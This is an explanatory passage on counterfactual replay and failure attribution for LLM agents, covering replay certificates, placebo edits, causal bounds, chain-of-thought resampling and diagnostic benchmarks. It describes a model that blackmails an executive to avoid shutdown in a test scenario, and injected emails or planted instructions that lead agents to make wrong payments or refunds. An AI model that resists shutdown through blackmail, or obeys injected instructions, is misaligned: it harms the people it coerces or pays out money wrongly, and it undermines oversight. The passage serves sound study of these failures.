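Pakhomov and Nijkamp demonstrated this with 24 saved states from a test environment for agents. They made the environment's tools fail at random in either 5% or 20% of calls. A fixed script that contained the correct solution replaced the agent, so no model was involved and any difference had to come from the environment. They took a snapshot of each state and restored five copies from it. They confirmed that the copies were identical by comparing hashes, short codes computed from the data that change if the data does.

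They restored each snapshot into processes that started with the original seed. The five copies then behaved identically in all 24 states, but they often differed from the live run, meaning the original execution that had carried on without interruption. The table shows how many of the 24 states gave a different continuation from the live run:

| What the researchers ran | 5% tool failures | 20% tool failures |
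|---|---|---|
| A fresh run from the beginning with the same seed | 0 | 0 |
| A state rebuilt by repeating the recorded actions with the same seed | 0 | 0 |
| A restored snapshot with the same seed | 9 | 20 |
| A restored snapshot with the random stream's position restored too | 0 | 0 |

The live run had already used some of its random numbers by the time of the snapshot. The restored copies started again from the beginning of the random number stream, so their tools failed at different moments. They matched the live run little better than copies using unrelated random sequences would, which the researchers estimated would differ from it in 45% and 84% of states. Saving the stream's position removed every difference.

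Agreement between the copies was therefore no evidence that they matched the original. The researchers could see the error only because they had a live run to compare them with. Without the record of that run, five identical replays would have looked like a success. The researchers could also have compared the replays with a state rebuilt from recorded actions, but this works only if the record of those actions survives.

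Comparing only the final results would also have hidden the problem, because the script retried failed calls and every version received the same final grade. A language model might react to a failed call by trying something else, so the effect on a real agent could be larger, but the experiment doesn't measure that.

### How many archived runs could be restored?

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, tried to restore all 71 failed runs in an archive of 147. The runs came from a GPT-4o agent in AppWorld, a simulated set of phone and internet apps that agents control by writing code. Liu and Lu reran the archived code without calling the model, to test whether AppWorld would respond as before. Their unusually complete record included the code, its printed output, and the changes it made to 12 databases.

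The researchers counted a run as restored only if it twice produced the same printed output, the same database changes, and the same verdict and test counts from the benchmark's automatic checker. With the settings they had reconstructed, including the seed, 42 of the 71 runs passed. When they reset the random stream before every step, 68 passed.

Of the 29 runs that failed the first time, 25 differed in the printed expiry times of login tokens, the temporary credentials an app issues when someone signs in. When the researchers let those runs continue, 24 ended with the same databases and verdict as the originals, and one timed out. The other four printed the same text but left different data behind, including password-reset codes. Under the second procedure, two runs failed only because error messages were worded slightly differently, and one exceeded its time limit.

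How many runs someone can restore therefore depends partly on what counts as a match. Ignoring the printed text would raise the first figure from 42 to 66, but that could be a mistake if an agent will read the text and act on it. Resetting the stream before each step gave better matches, but the original software didn't necessarily do that.

Two restorations could pass all the checks and still behave differently afterwards. In one such case, one procedure had created 20 different login tokens and the other had created the same token repeatedly. The researchers then ran a short program that logged out and tried to use an earlier token. The first restored world accepted the token and added a playlist, while the second rejected it. An investigator who resumed an agent from these two states could mistake that difference for an effect of something in the agent's context.

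These results come from one old version of one simulated environment. In a small check on another benchmark, all 12 selected runs matched. Without the archived output and database changes, Liu and Lu could still have run the code, but they couldn't have told which restorations were faithful.

### Replay certificates

Pakhomov and Nijkamp want researchers to report this kind of evidence routinely. Under their proposed standard, anyone who says an agent failed because of something in its history should support the claim with counterfactual replay, which means rerunning the agent with that thing removed, replaced or attributed to another source. They would also accept a less demanding method of estimating causes if researchers had validated it against such experiments.

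They use a collection of 24,000 agent runs to illustrate the risk of relying on transcripts. Among the attacks they could classify, 84.6% of the tasks delivered the malicious content through a service's response. The share was nearly the same, 84.9%, among runs that ended in unsafe behavior, so that high figure alone doesn't show that service responses are especially dangerous. After adjusting for the type of attack and behavior, they couldn't tell whether service responses were more dangerous than other routes.

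The second part of the standard is a replay certificate, which measures how often restored runs agree with a separate reference run when nothing in the history has been changed. The reference can be the live run or one rebuilt from recorded actions, but agreement among restored copies isn't enough. Researchers should set the required level of agreement in advance, measure it on the same system and provider they use for the investigation, and count failed restorations.

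The evidence needed to show that a restored run matches the reference depends on the claim being made. To say what would have happened in one particular run, researchers need to replay it exactly, with the same random numbers as the reference. For claims about probabilities, they need to repeat the run and show that the results stay within a chosen margin of the reference on a named measure. They should also show that their comparison can detect a real difference, for instance by introducing one deliberately.

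Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that several existing methods resume agents from intermediate states, but none of those they reviewed reports a measured certificate. For example, a study that compares agents before and after compaction checks that both versions follow the same recorded steps, but not that they reach the same state. Neither of Pakhomov and Nijkamp's own measurements applies the full standard they propose, and they have not run the larger experiment they outline.

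The purchasing company could attempt only the distributional kind of certificate, by replaying ordinary invoices and comparing the error rate with the agent's past rate of three in 1,000. With errors this rare, even 1,000 replays would give only a rough answer. If the replays were faithful, they would produce about three wrong payments on average, but any number from zero to seven would be unsurprising.

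## How does counterfactual replay show what an action depended on?

A log may show that an agent read an email before it made a payment, but not that it paid because of the email. To find out, investigators have to change the email and see whether the agent acts differently. In their survey of log analysis, Wang and colleagues separate this kind of evidence from correlations and from comparisons with past failures. One of the methods they describe, DoVer, modifies a suspected message, instruction or plan and reruns the rest of the task.

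### The procedure

For the purchasing agent, a counterfactual replay would go like this:

1. Rebuild the state the agent acted from, including its context and the supplier database, and check that unchanged replays match its known behaviour.
2. Choose the branching point, which is the step from which the agent will decide afresh.
3. Write the hypothesis as an edit. "The agent paid the wrong account because of an altered email" becomes two contexts that differ only in that email.
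4. Run the agent many times from the branching point in each context.
5. Run it again with a placebo edit, which changes the context in a similar way but leaves out the suspected cause. Here that could mean swapping the altered email for an ordinary one of the same length.
6. Compare how often the agent makes the wrong payment in each version.

Where the replay starts matters because an agent may decide on an action some steps before taking it. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) describes a customer-service agent that reads a message containing a planted instruction, looks up an order, decides to refund it, and then issues the refund. The refund call only carries out the earlier decision. Shah's method keeps the recorded actions up to a given step and reruns the agent from there. Rerunning from an early, irrelevant step can still change the outcome, because the agent also redoes the later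 step that mattered. Shah therefore looks for the last step from which a rerun still clearly changes the outcome.

This search needs a record of the intermediate steps. The purchasing company has lost its record, so it can branch only at the start of the run. It may learn that the email mattered, but not when the agent committed to the payment.

A well-chosen edit also distinguishes between rival explanations. In *'Put the Car on the Stand'* (Judson, Elacqua and colleagues, 2023), a simulated self-driving car enters a junction without the right of way while another car is signalling a turn, and they collide. The self-driving car may have been driving reasonably, recklessly, or with the purpose of causing a crash. Two questions are enough to tell these apart: whether a different turn signal from the other car could have made it wait, and whether it would have waited if it had arrived first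 and the other car had not been signalling. A different signal could have made only the reasonable car wait, and only the crash-seeking car would have waited in the second case. The reckless car would not have waited in either.

Judson and colleagues had the car's logs and its program, which they translated into logic, so they could prove what the car would do across whole families of situations. Replaying a language model can only estimate how often it would take a given action.

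### How many replays are enough?

The effect of an input is the difference it makes to the probability of the action $a$:

$$\Delta = P(a \mid \text{input present}) - P(a \mid \text{input absent})$$

Suppose the company runs 50 replays of each kind and sees 30 wrong payments with the altered email and 5 without it. The estimated effect is 60% minus 10%, or 50 percentage points. The usual 95% interval is

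$$0.50 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{50} + \frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{50}} \approx 0.50 \pm 0.16$$

so the true effect probably lies between 34 and 66 points. Halving the width of the interval would take four times as many replays. The interval covers only chance variation between replays, not mistakes in the rebuilt context.

Investigators should not conclude that an action was impossible because it never occurs in replay. If it has a probability of $p$ in each replay, the chance of not seeing it in $n$ replays is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$ (the rule of three). With no wrong payments in 30 replays, the true rate could still be nearly 10%. Pakhomov and Nijkamp use a slightly stricter limit for their snapshot experiment, where finding no differences in 24 states would be compatible with a true rate of 14%. They consider this figure only indicative because the states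 were not a random sample.

At the agent's usual error rate of three in 1,000, the same arithmetic means investigators need about 1,000 replays for a 95% chance of seeing at least one wrong payment.

Trying many edits also produces false alarms. At the 95% level, about one in twenty edits with no effect will appear to have one. The problem is worse if a single success counts as proof. *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces a step in a failed run with several alternatives, re-executes the later steps, and calls the original step responsible if any alternative leads to success. If an unchanged replay would pay the right account 40% of the time, five replacements that make no difference have a 92% chance of producing at least one success. Shah avoids this by redrawing the step many times without editing it and reporting the rates with intervals.

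### What else did the edit change?

When investigators delete the altered email, they remove the false bank details along with an urgent tone, a familiar name and several hundred tokens. Removing any of these might explain why the agent now makes fewer mistakes.

Investigators can narrow down the cause by replacing the altered email with a placebo, an ordinary email of the same length from the same sender. If the agent pays wrongly in 10% of these replays, the same rate as with no email, something in the altered email's content must be responsible. If it pays wrongly in 50%, most of the effect comes from having an extra email of any kind. To find out which part of the content matters, the investigators can vary one part at a time, for example by restoring the correct account number but keeping the urgent tone.

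Pakhomov and Nijkamp list placebos as one of four ways to edit an agent's history, along with repairing an error, inserting one, and attributing the same text to a different source. Changing the source alone can have a large effect. In one experiment they cite, researchers moved wrong claims, word for word, between the model's own reasoning and messages from users, tools or memory. The rate at which models explicitly corrected the claims rose by 23 to 93 points. Investigators who rebuild a context therefore need to know whether the bank details arrived in an email, a tool result or the agent's own notes.

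A control also has to match the real intervention in everything except the change being tested. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, a method called REFLECT sends the agent a message that repairs a suspected error, and as controls it sends placebo messages and repairs to the wrong step. But it runs the real repair at temperature 0 and the controls at 0.2, so they differ in temperature as well as in the message.

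An edit can also fail to remove its target, for instance because the account number appears again further down. The result would then look like evidence that the number didn't matter. *EDGE* (2026) guards against this by having a language model check that the suspected error is gone. If it is, a second check compares how the original and edited runs continued.

Edits that look out of place can make a real cause seem weak. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) studied a test scenario in which a model working as a company's email agent learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. In some runs, the model blackmails the executive. The researchers inserted sentences meant to discourage this into the model's reasoning, such as expressions of doubt. Handwritten sentences, and sentences copied from other runs or other models, barely changed how often blackmail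 occurred, and the model often ignored or quickly overrode them. Sentences with similar meanings that the model itself had produced at that point had much larger effects, and some eliminated the blackmail altogether.

This experiment edited reasoning rather than emails, but the purchasing company faces a similar risk. If the investigators' invented email is less convincing than the real one, their replays will understate the real email's effect.

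### When earlier steps carry the behaviour forward

If investigators replay a run from the middle with an input removed, the steps they keep may already reflect that input. Macar and colleagues measured this with multiple-choice questions. They gave a model a hint favouring a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B. From 40 questions on which the hint worked, they selected reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint, kept the first part of that reasoning, and had the model finish it 100 times. The model gave the hinted answer more often as they kept more of the reasoning, and the rate usually rose gradually instead of jumping at one sentence.

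An investigator who removed the hint late in the reasoning would have seen little change and might have concluded that the hint had no influence. Similarly, if the purchasing agent read an altered email at step 2 and wrote "supplier has a new account" at step 5, deleting the email and resuming at step 8 would leave that note in place.

An email's influence can also persist outside the agent's context. If the agent had already copied the false details into the supplier database, deleting the email from its context would leave the database wrong. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that such a replay measures only the direct effect of what the agent sees, and may combine a history and a state of the world that would never occur together. To measure the email's total effect, investigators have to start the replay branch before the agent reads the email, or edit both the history and the database.

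Whoever runs the replay must also choose whether to keep the steps after the edit as recorded or let the agent redo them. Only letting the agent redo them can show whether it would have taken a different path. *When Failures Propagate* (2026), a study of agents that answer questions through several rounds of searching, compares the two options after repairing a step and warns against treating them as interchangeable.

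The purchasing company avoids most of this trouble because it has no intermediate steps to keep and starts every replay before the agent has read anything.

### Causes that back each other up

Suppose the agent received an altered email and the supplier database also contained the false account number. These invented rates show what replays might find:

| Altered email | False database entry | Wrong payments |
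|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 62% |
| Removed | Present | 60% |
| Present | Corrected | 60% |
| Removed | Corrected | 5% |

Removing either one alone lowers the rate by 2 points, which would be too small to detect with 50 replays of each kind, but removing both lowers it by 57 points. Investigators who tested only one at a time would wrongly conclude that the action depended on neither.

The opposite happens when an action needs two causes together. For example, the agent might accept new bank details from an email only when it also has a deadline to meet. Removing either the email or the deadline would then eliminate the whole effect, so adding the two results would count it twice. Shah also describes how each of two jointly necessary steps can look almost irrelevant if investigators redraw one while leaving the other to chance.

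The Shapley value, from game theory, can divide the credit by averaging the difference an input makes over every order in which the inputs could be added. In the table, the email adds 55 points if it comes first (from 5% to 60%) and 2 points if it comes second (from 60% to 62%), so its share is 28.5 points. The database entry gets the same share, and together they account for the full 57-point increase.

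Shah tested this approach on simple probability models built with known causes. Where two steps jointly caused a failure, the method assigned them shares of 0.44 and 0.45 and assigned almost nothing to an irrelevant third step. The shares totaled 0.909, against a true value of 0.91. A test on such simple models doesn't show how well the method works on real agents.

The number of runs is another obstacle. Ten inputs have 1,024 combinations, and replaying each one 50 times would take 51,200 runs, so Shah samples some of the possible orders instead. The shares also leave out information that is in the table. Two inputs get equal shares when either alone is enough to produce the action, but also when the action requires both, and a company would need different fixes for the two cases.

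### Would this run have gone otherwise?

An effect of 50 points means that altered emails make wrong payments more common in this context. It doesn't show whether this particular run would have paid the right account without the email, which is what someone assigning blame usually wants to know. Some runs go wrong without any email, and this could have been one of them.

The probability of necessity is the probability that an outcome would not have happened without the suspected cause, given that both occurred. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013, dating from 2000) shows that this probability usually can't be calculated exactly from rates, but it can be bounded.

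To see why, imagine fixing all of a run's random draws in advance, so that each context leads to one definite outcome. Some sets of draws lead to a wrong payment whether or not the email is present. Call their share $b$. Others lead to one only with the email (share $w$), only without it (share $v$), or not at all. The replays give two equations:

$$b + w = 0.6 \qquad b + v = 0.1$$

The original run had the email and paid the wrong account, so its draws belong to $b$ or $w$. The probability of necessity is $w/(b+w)$, the fraction of those draws for which the email was needed. The second equation limits $b$ to at most 0.1, so $w$ is at least 0.5 and the probability is at least $0.5/0.6$, or 83%. The equations also allow $b$ to be zero, in which case the probability is 100%.

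If the rate without the email were 40% instead, $b$ could be as large as 0.4 and $w$ as small as 0.2. The range would then run from 33% to 100%. In general, with a rate of $p_1$ with the cause and $p_0$ without it,

$$\frac{\max(0,\; p_1 - p_0)}{p_1} \;\le\; PN \;\le\; \frac{\min(p_1,\; 1 - p_0)}{p_1}$$

More replays make the two ends of the range more precise but don't bring them together. With only 50 replays of each kind, the 83% could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 93%.

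These bounds assume that nothing influences both the presence of the email and the outcome. This assumption holds in the replays because the investigators decide which runs contain the email. It might not hold for the original run if, for example, fraudsters send their emails on busy days, when the agent makes more errors anyway.

The bounds also apply only if the email arrived, and the purchasing company doesn't know whether it did. The company earlier used the mail server's log and these same replay rates to estimate a 60% probability that it had. The probability that an altered email arrived and the payment depended on it is therefore between 50% and 60%.

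According to Tian and Pearl, courts have often required that a suspected cause at least double the risk of harm. When the risk more than doubles, the lower bound on the probability that the harm depended on the cause exceeds 50%. A risk of 60% with the cause meets this standard easily if the risk without it is 10%, but not if it is 40%. Even in the second case, the probability that the harm depended on the cause could still be as high as 100%.

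Monotonicity is the assumption that the email could never have prevented a wrong payment. If it holds, $v$ is zero and the probability of necessity equals the lower bound of the range. The assumption may fail, because an odd-looking email might sometimes make the agent check the supplier's details and avoid a mistake it would otherwise have made.

Records of ordinary behaviour can narrow the range too. Tian and Pearl use an invented drug trial in which 16 in 1,000 patients die with the drug and 14 in 1,000 without it. By itself, the trial puts the lower bound at only 12.5%. But suppose half of all patients choose to take the drug, and 2 in 1,000 of them die, against 28 in 1,000 of the others. Deaths among non-users alone then equal 14 per 1,000 of the whole population, which is the total expected if nobody took the drug, so every user who died would have survived without it. A company that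 still had the emails from many other runs could combine them with its replays in the same way. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows that incomplete knowledge of how the causes are connected can also tighten the bounds.

Tian and Pearl caution that these probabilities are too crude for processes with several stages, where the path from cause to effect matters. For example, if the database entry in the earlier table stays in place as a backup cause, the email's probability of necessity is between 3% and 65%. It could be as low as 3% even if the agent copied the account number straight from the email.

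### Inferring the lost random draws

Judea Pearl's method for answering "what would have happened?" has three steps. Investigators infer the hidden random factors from what happened (abduction), change the suspected cause (action), and work out the new outcome with the same random factors (prediction). An ordinary counterfactual replay skips abduction and draws new random factors.

Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, apply the three steps to random choices among several options. They wanted to examine how individual patients might have fared under a different treatment policy. Their approach relies on a known way of making such choices. For a language model, it adds a separate random number $g_i$ to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total:

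$$\text{token} = \arg\max_i \left( \frac{z_i}{T} + g_i \right), \qquad g_i = -\log(-\log u_i)$$

Each $u_i$ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so $g_i$ has a Gumbel distribution. The result has exactly the same probabilities as ordinary sampling.

The observed token rules out many possible sets of random numbers. If the agent wrote "pay", then "pay" must have had the highest total of score plus random number. Investigators can draw a plausible total for "pay", draw lower totals for all the other tokens, and subtract the scores to recover a possible set of random numbers. They then calculate the model's scores for the edited context, add the same random numbers, and see which token has the highest total. Many sets of random numbers fit the observed text, so they repeat this many times and report how often each outcome occurs.

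Suppose the purchasing agent's decision was a single choice between the right and the wrong account, and its probability of choosing the wrong one was 60% with the email and 10% without it. Under the Gumbel method, if the agent chose the wrong account with the email, there is an 83% chance it would have chosen the right one without it. This is the lower end of the Tian and Pearl range because, as Oberst and Sontag prove, the method implies monotonicity when there are only two options.

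The same rates can also come from a mechanism with a different probability of necessity. Suppose the software draws one number between 0 and 1. With the email in the context, it picks the wrong account if the number is below 0.6, and without the email, it does so if the number is above 0.9. Replays would again show rates of 60% and 10%, but the probability of necessity would be 100% because no number leads to the wrong account in both contexts. No quantity of replays could show which mechanism the software used.

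Oberst and Sontag acknowledge that the data cannot test their assumption. They defend it as more intuitive because it allows the outcome to switch only to an option that has become more likely relative to the one observed. Someone with access to the serving software could look up how it draws tokens, but the answer might then depend on an arbitrary detail such as the order of the software's vocabulary list.

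Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, adapted the method to whole texts. In one test they edited the model GPT2-XL to place the Louvre in Rome. They took 75 sentences in which the original model had put the museum in Paris, inferred the random draws behind them, and generated what the edited model would have written with the same draws. About 55% of the new sentences named Rome and the rest still named Paris. Many also changed in unrelated ways, partly because one different token alters everything that follows.

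Reusing random numbers recovered from the original text is a problem for explaining an agent's actions. Once the new text diverges, the method applies numbers recovered from one sentence to the words of another. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) also points out that the method always makes the original token more likely to reappear in the new text. That increase may have little to do with whether the agent would have taken the same action.

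The method requires the tokens the agent wrote, the context in which it wrote them, and the model's scores. The purchasing company has lost most of the first two. If it ran the model itself, it could generate new runs with the email, keep those that ended in the wrong payment, and repeat each one without the email using the same random numbers. The result would be an average over runs that could have happened, and it would still depend on the assumption about how the draws work.

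### Resampling inside the written reasoning

Where the chain of thought survives, investigators can branch at any sentence in it. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, did this with an open-weight reasoning model on ten difficult mathematics problems. They took one correct and one incorrect solution to each, averaging 144 sentences. For each sentence, they had the model continue 100 times with the sentence in place and 100 times from just before it. In the second set they kept only continuations that began with a sentence of clearly different meaning, since a paraphrase would reveal little. The importance of sentence $S_i$ is

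$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{KL}\left[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\right]$$

Here $A$ is the final answer with the sentence, $A'$ is the answer without it, and $T_i$ is the replacement, which must differ in meaning from the original. $D_{KL}$ measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero if they are identical.

Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step tended to matter most. In one solution, the model had to count the binary digits of a number written in base 16 and was heading for the wrong answer, 20. Its thirteenth sentence was a plan to convert the number to decimal first, and the share of continuations that reached the right answer, 19, then rose sharply. Some earlier studies interrupted the model and demanded an immediate answer. That method would have missed the importance of this sentence, because the calculations that made it useful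 came later.

Macar and colleagues found that when they removed a sentence, the model often expressed the same idea a few sentences later, so they resampled repeatedly until the idea no longer appeared. In the blackmail scenario, sentences about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts, and their absence hardly changed how often the model resorted to blackmail. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail were harder to remove, and removing them changed the blackmail rate more. The researchers call the self-preservation result a null finding and don't treat it as proof that self-preservation played no part, since a model could have an aim that it never writes down.

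The method also takes a lot of compute. At 100 continuations per sentence, an average solution from Bogdan and colleagues could require more than 14,000 continuations. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) proposes a less compute-intensive alternative. It estimates how each part of the reasoning depends on earlier parts, and it can use edits that remove several parts at once.

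All of these experiments started from a complete record of the model's reasoning. Without one, investigators can't branch from the original sentences, but they can still study new reasoning, as Macar and colleagues did when a model decided whether to interview job applicants. They generated 500 chains of thought for each version of a résumé and restarted the model once from every sentence. They then grouped similar sentences and measured how the chance of an interview changed after each kind. Remarks that an applicant was overqualified, for example, made a rejection more likely.

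The purchasing company could apply the same approach to its replays if it can see the model's full reasoning. It might find that the agent usually pays the wrong account after writing in its reasoning that the supplier has changed banks, but it wouldn't know whether the agent wrote anything like that in the original run.

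## How often do these methods find a cause that is already known?

In a real investigation nobody can look up the right answer, so researchers measure accuracy on cases whose cause they already know. Most of these cases are failed runs, and the usual task is to identify the decisive step, roughly where the run went wrong. If several agents worked together, the task also includes identifying the responsible agent.

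### Where the known answers come from

In Who&When, the 2025 benchmark that much later work builds on, annotators labelled the decisive step in each of 184 failed runs. The decisive step is the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed, so the labels are judgements about what a correction would have done. Models of the time identified the labelled step in 25.5% of cases on one of the benchmark's two sets of runs and 8.8% on the other.

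People can reasonably disagree about these labels. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent lets it through. The invention is decisive under Who&When's definition. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, blame the checker instead, because the run could still have succeeded until the check failed. Even with that rule written down, their annotators' first independent labels scored 0.64 for the step and 0.72 for the responsible agent, on a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

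*Who&When Pro* (2026) avoids this problem by causing the failure deliberately. Its software takes a successful run, replays the opening steps exactly, and then injects an error. This produced 12,326 failed runs with known labels, drawn from 26 benchmarks. Exact replay matters because an agent that starts over may behave differently before the error is injected, and the run could then fail for another reason.

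When researchers inject an error into an agent's run, they know where the mistake entered and that the run then failed. But agents' own mistakes may look different, and an injected error doesn't show why an agent would make such a mistake, because the researchers introduced it.

Other researchers start with natural failures and test whether a different action would have made the run succeed. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) used simulated airline and retail customer service, where a run succeeds only if the database ends in the right state. They searched each failed run for the earliest database change after which the correct actions could no longer produce that state. Only 66 of 596 failures contained such a change. In the others, the agent had stopped before finishing but had done nothing that ruled out success.

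If correcting a step fixes the outcome, then the outcome depended on that step, but the error may have begun at a different one. For example, investigators might fix the purchasing agent's run either by making the agent open the supplier database at step 3 or by correcting the account number at step 9.

Both designs also explain why a run failed, which is a narrower question than why the agent acted. The purchasing company would learn nothing new from the answer "step 9, the payment". It wants to know what the agent based its decision to pay on, which very few of these benchmark labels record.

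### How often models name the right step

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on Who&When transcripts. On the shorter runs, which average 9 steps, the models named the right step in 43% to 52% of cases and the right agent in 57% to 67%. On the longer runs, which average 29 steps, they named the right step in only 25% to 39% of cases, but the right agent in 57% to 82%. The percentages are consistent with test sets of 63 short runs and 28 long ones, so small differences between models mean little.

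Models do better when software makes them trace how information moved through the run. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first has a model map which steps used the results of earlier steps. The model then marks suspicious steps, traces each one forwards to its effects and backwards to its sources, and chooses the decisive step.

In one Who&When run, a group of agents had to count the films that appeared in two top-ten lists. One agent retrieved a table at step 12, another compared the lists at step 16, and the system gave the wrong total at step 19. The table included *Demon Slayer* in tenth place, but the second agent had left it out. DeFA correctly identified step 16 as the mistake, but not why the model skipped a film that was in the table.

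Deng and colleagues compared DeFA with a single prompt that showed the model the whole transcript. These are the results with the model GLM-5.2:

| Runs | Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, 184 runs | Single prompt | 62.5% | 17.9% |
| Who&When, 184 runs | DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Who&When Pro, 300 text runs | Single prompt | 67.4% | 69.7% |
| Who&When Pro, 300 text runs | DeFA | 85.4% | 80.3% |

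(For Who&When Pro, the agent figures cover only the 89 runs that involved several agents.)

The same model with the same kind of prompt found the right step four times as often on Who&When Pro as on Who&When. Injected errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, or the older benchmark's labels may be less reliable. Its transcripts also omit what each agent was shown, which may make the right step harder to find. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, but 80% is probably too optimistic for natural failures.

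Accuracy depends heavily on run length. On Who&When runs of 33 to 130 steps, DeFA found the right step only 17.2% of the time. On Who&When Pro, it named the type of error correctly in only 41% of runs, so it often found an error but misclassified it.

A method may also score well without analyzing the run. In Naagarajan and Streif's data, a rule that always names the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time. Most of those agents had given up early, and the convention in such cases is to label the point where the agent gave up, which is near the end of the run. On failures where replay could confirm the decisive step, the rule did little better than chance.

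Naagarajan and Streif therefore subtract what such a rule would achieve:

$$L = \text{accuracy of the method} - \text{accuracy of the best positional rule}$$

Each candidate rule picks the same position in every run, either the first, middle or last step. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers choose the best rule on half of the runs and score it on the other half. The methods they tested did no better than this rule on runs where the agent had given up, although several published systems still clearly beat it on other data.

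A model's activations may also contain information that its answers don't reflect. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the activations of small open-weight models as they read the transcripts. On the shorter runs, a probe on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model found the right step 48% of the time, while the model's own answers were right at most 14% of the time. Only the probe was trained on labelled runs, so part of the gap may come from learning where labels tend to fall.

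### Does the diagnosis repair the run?

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) scores a diagnosis by what happens when someone acts on it. Its agents refund customers, handle product recalls and correct stock records in the simulated back office of an online retailer.

A second model, the diagnoser, reads the complete failed run. It is told that the run failed but not why, and it picks one step and one action to replace it. The software then restores the state before that step, checking that every tool result matches the recorded one. Finally, it runs the replacement action and lets the original agent continue without further help.

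The software does this five times. It also runs five placebos, in which it executes the agent's original action at the same step and lets the agent continue with fresh random draws. The score, called causal repair, is the difference between the two success rates:

$$\hat\rho(t,a') = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(t,a') - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(t,a_t)$$

Here $t$ is the chosen step, $a_t$ is the original action, $a'$ is its replacement, and $Y_j$ is 1 if continuation $j$ succeeds and 0 if it fails. The software deletes or shortens free text in the replacement, so the diagnoser can't simply tell the agent what to do.

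In one failed run, the diagnosers' scores varied widely with the step they changed. An agent handling a complaint about late deliveries had issued several refunds, and the automatic check then marked its email as missing or incomplete. Seven of the 13 diagnosers replaced the email at step 43. Each scored +80 points because all five of their continuations succeeded, compared with one of the five placebo continuations. Claude Fable 5.1 went back to step 34 and made the agent look up an order, which scored +60. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed a refund at step 42 and scored −60, because all five of its continuations failed while three of the five placebo continuations succeeded.

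Steps 34 and 43 both count as good answers, although they are nine steps apart. Canale and Soulis accept this because they are measuring whether an intervention works. They say a study of why agents fail would also need labels for the original cause.

They kept only failures that tended to recur. An agent had to fail the task in at least two of three attempts, and replaying its original action from an early restart point had to lead to success no more than 20% of the time. This left 62 failed runs, averaging 66 steps. Even so, when the software picked a step at random and replayed the original action, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time. Without placebos, diagnosers would have received credit for recoveries like these.

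Grok 4.7 had the highest score, +51.3 points, with a 95% interval from 40 to 63. GPT-6.1 Sol scored +45.2, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored +42.9, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored +36.1. Claude Haiku 5.5 had the lowest score, +32.3. None of the 78 differences between pairs of models remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The Claude models ran below their highest reasoning setting, and Haiku gained 15 points when the researchers raised its setting. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model.

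Always choosing the last step doesn't work well here. When the researchers forced GPT-6.1 Sol to do so, its score fell from +45.2 to +28.1. Diagnoses also varied between attempts. GPT-6 Luna chose the same step on a second attempt in only 74% of runs, so an investigator should probably ask more than once.

These scores come from one simulated company, and a single small model produced 41 of the 62 failures. They also exclude accidents like the one the purchasing company is investigating. Even with the altered email in its context, the purchasing agent pays the right account in 40% of replays, and the limit for inclusion was 20%. The diagnosers also had complete transcripts. The software needed the recorded actions to restore the state before a chosen step, and the tool results to check the restoration.

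### Stepping in before the mistake

Canale and Soulis also tested whether models could prevent failures while a run was under way. The supervising model received each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, before it was carried out, and could replace one per run. Its input didn't include the run's outcome. They used the same 62 failed runs and added 25 successful ones to check for false alarms. They subtracted 5 points from the net score for each intervention.

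| Model | Repair after the fact, 62 failed runs | Live repair, same runs | Live net score, all 87 runs | False alarms in 25 successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +47.1 | +45.5 | +29.1 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Not tested | +43.5 | +27.5 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +32.3 | +35.5 | +21.7 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +37.1 | +32.9 | +19.7 | 8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +45.2 | +30.6 | +18.1 | 3 |

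GPT-6.1 Sol was the only model with a statistically significant gap between the two tasks. It tended to intervene early by making the agent read something, such as a policy or an order, and the agent could still make its original mistake later. In 40% of the runs, it intervened at an earlier step than the one it named when it diagnosed the same run afterwards.

Hindsight helps because the reader knows something went wrong. Naagarajan and Streif asked a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model whether each of their customer-service runs had failed. It labeled 99% of them failures, and its confidence was no better than chance at separating failures from successes. Knowing the correct result helps too. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the best transcript-only method found the right step in 30.3% of runs when given the correct result, and in 26.1% when not. The purchasing company at least knows which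 account the agent should have paid.

### Reading the transcript or executing the change

Most of the methods above only read existing records, without running anything. DeFA has a model judge whether a correction would have led to success but never runs the correction. *DoVer* (2025), REFLECT and Shah's Causal Agent Replay do execute the changes they test.

Executing a change gives stronger evidence than imagining it, but there is less data on how often it finds the right cause. Shah validated Causal Agent Replay on only two synthetic causal models. One was the test with two jointly necessary steps described earlier. In the other, the second of three steps decided the outcome, and the method identified that step.

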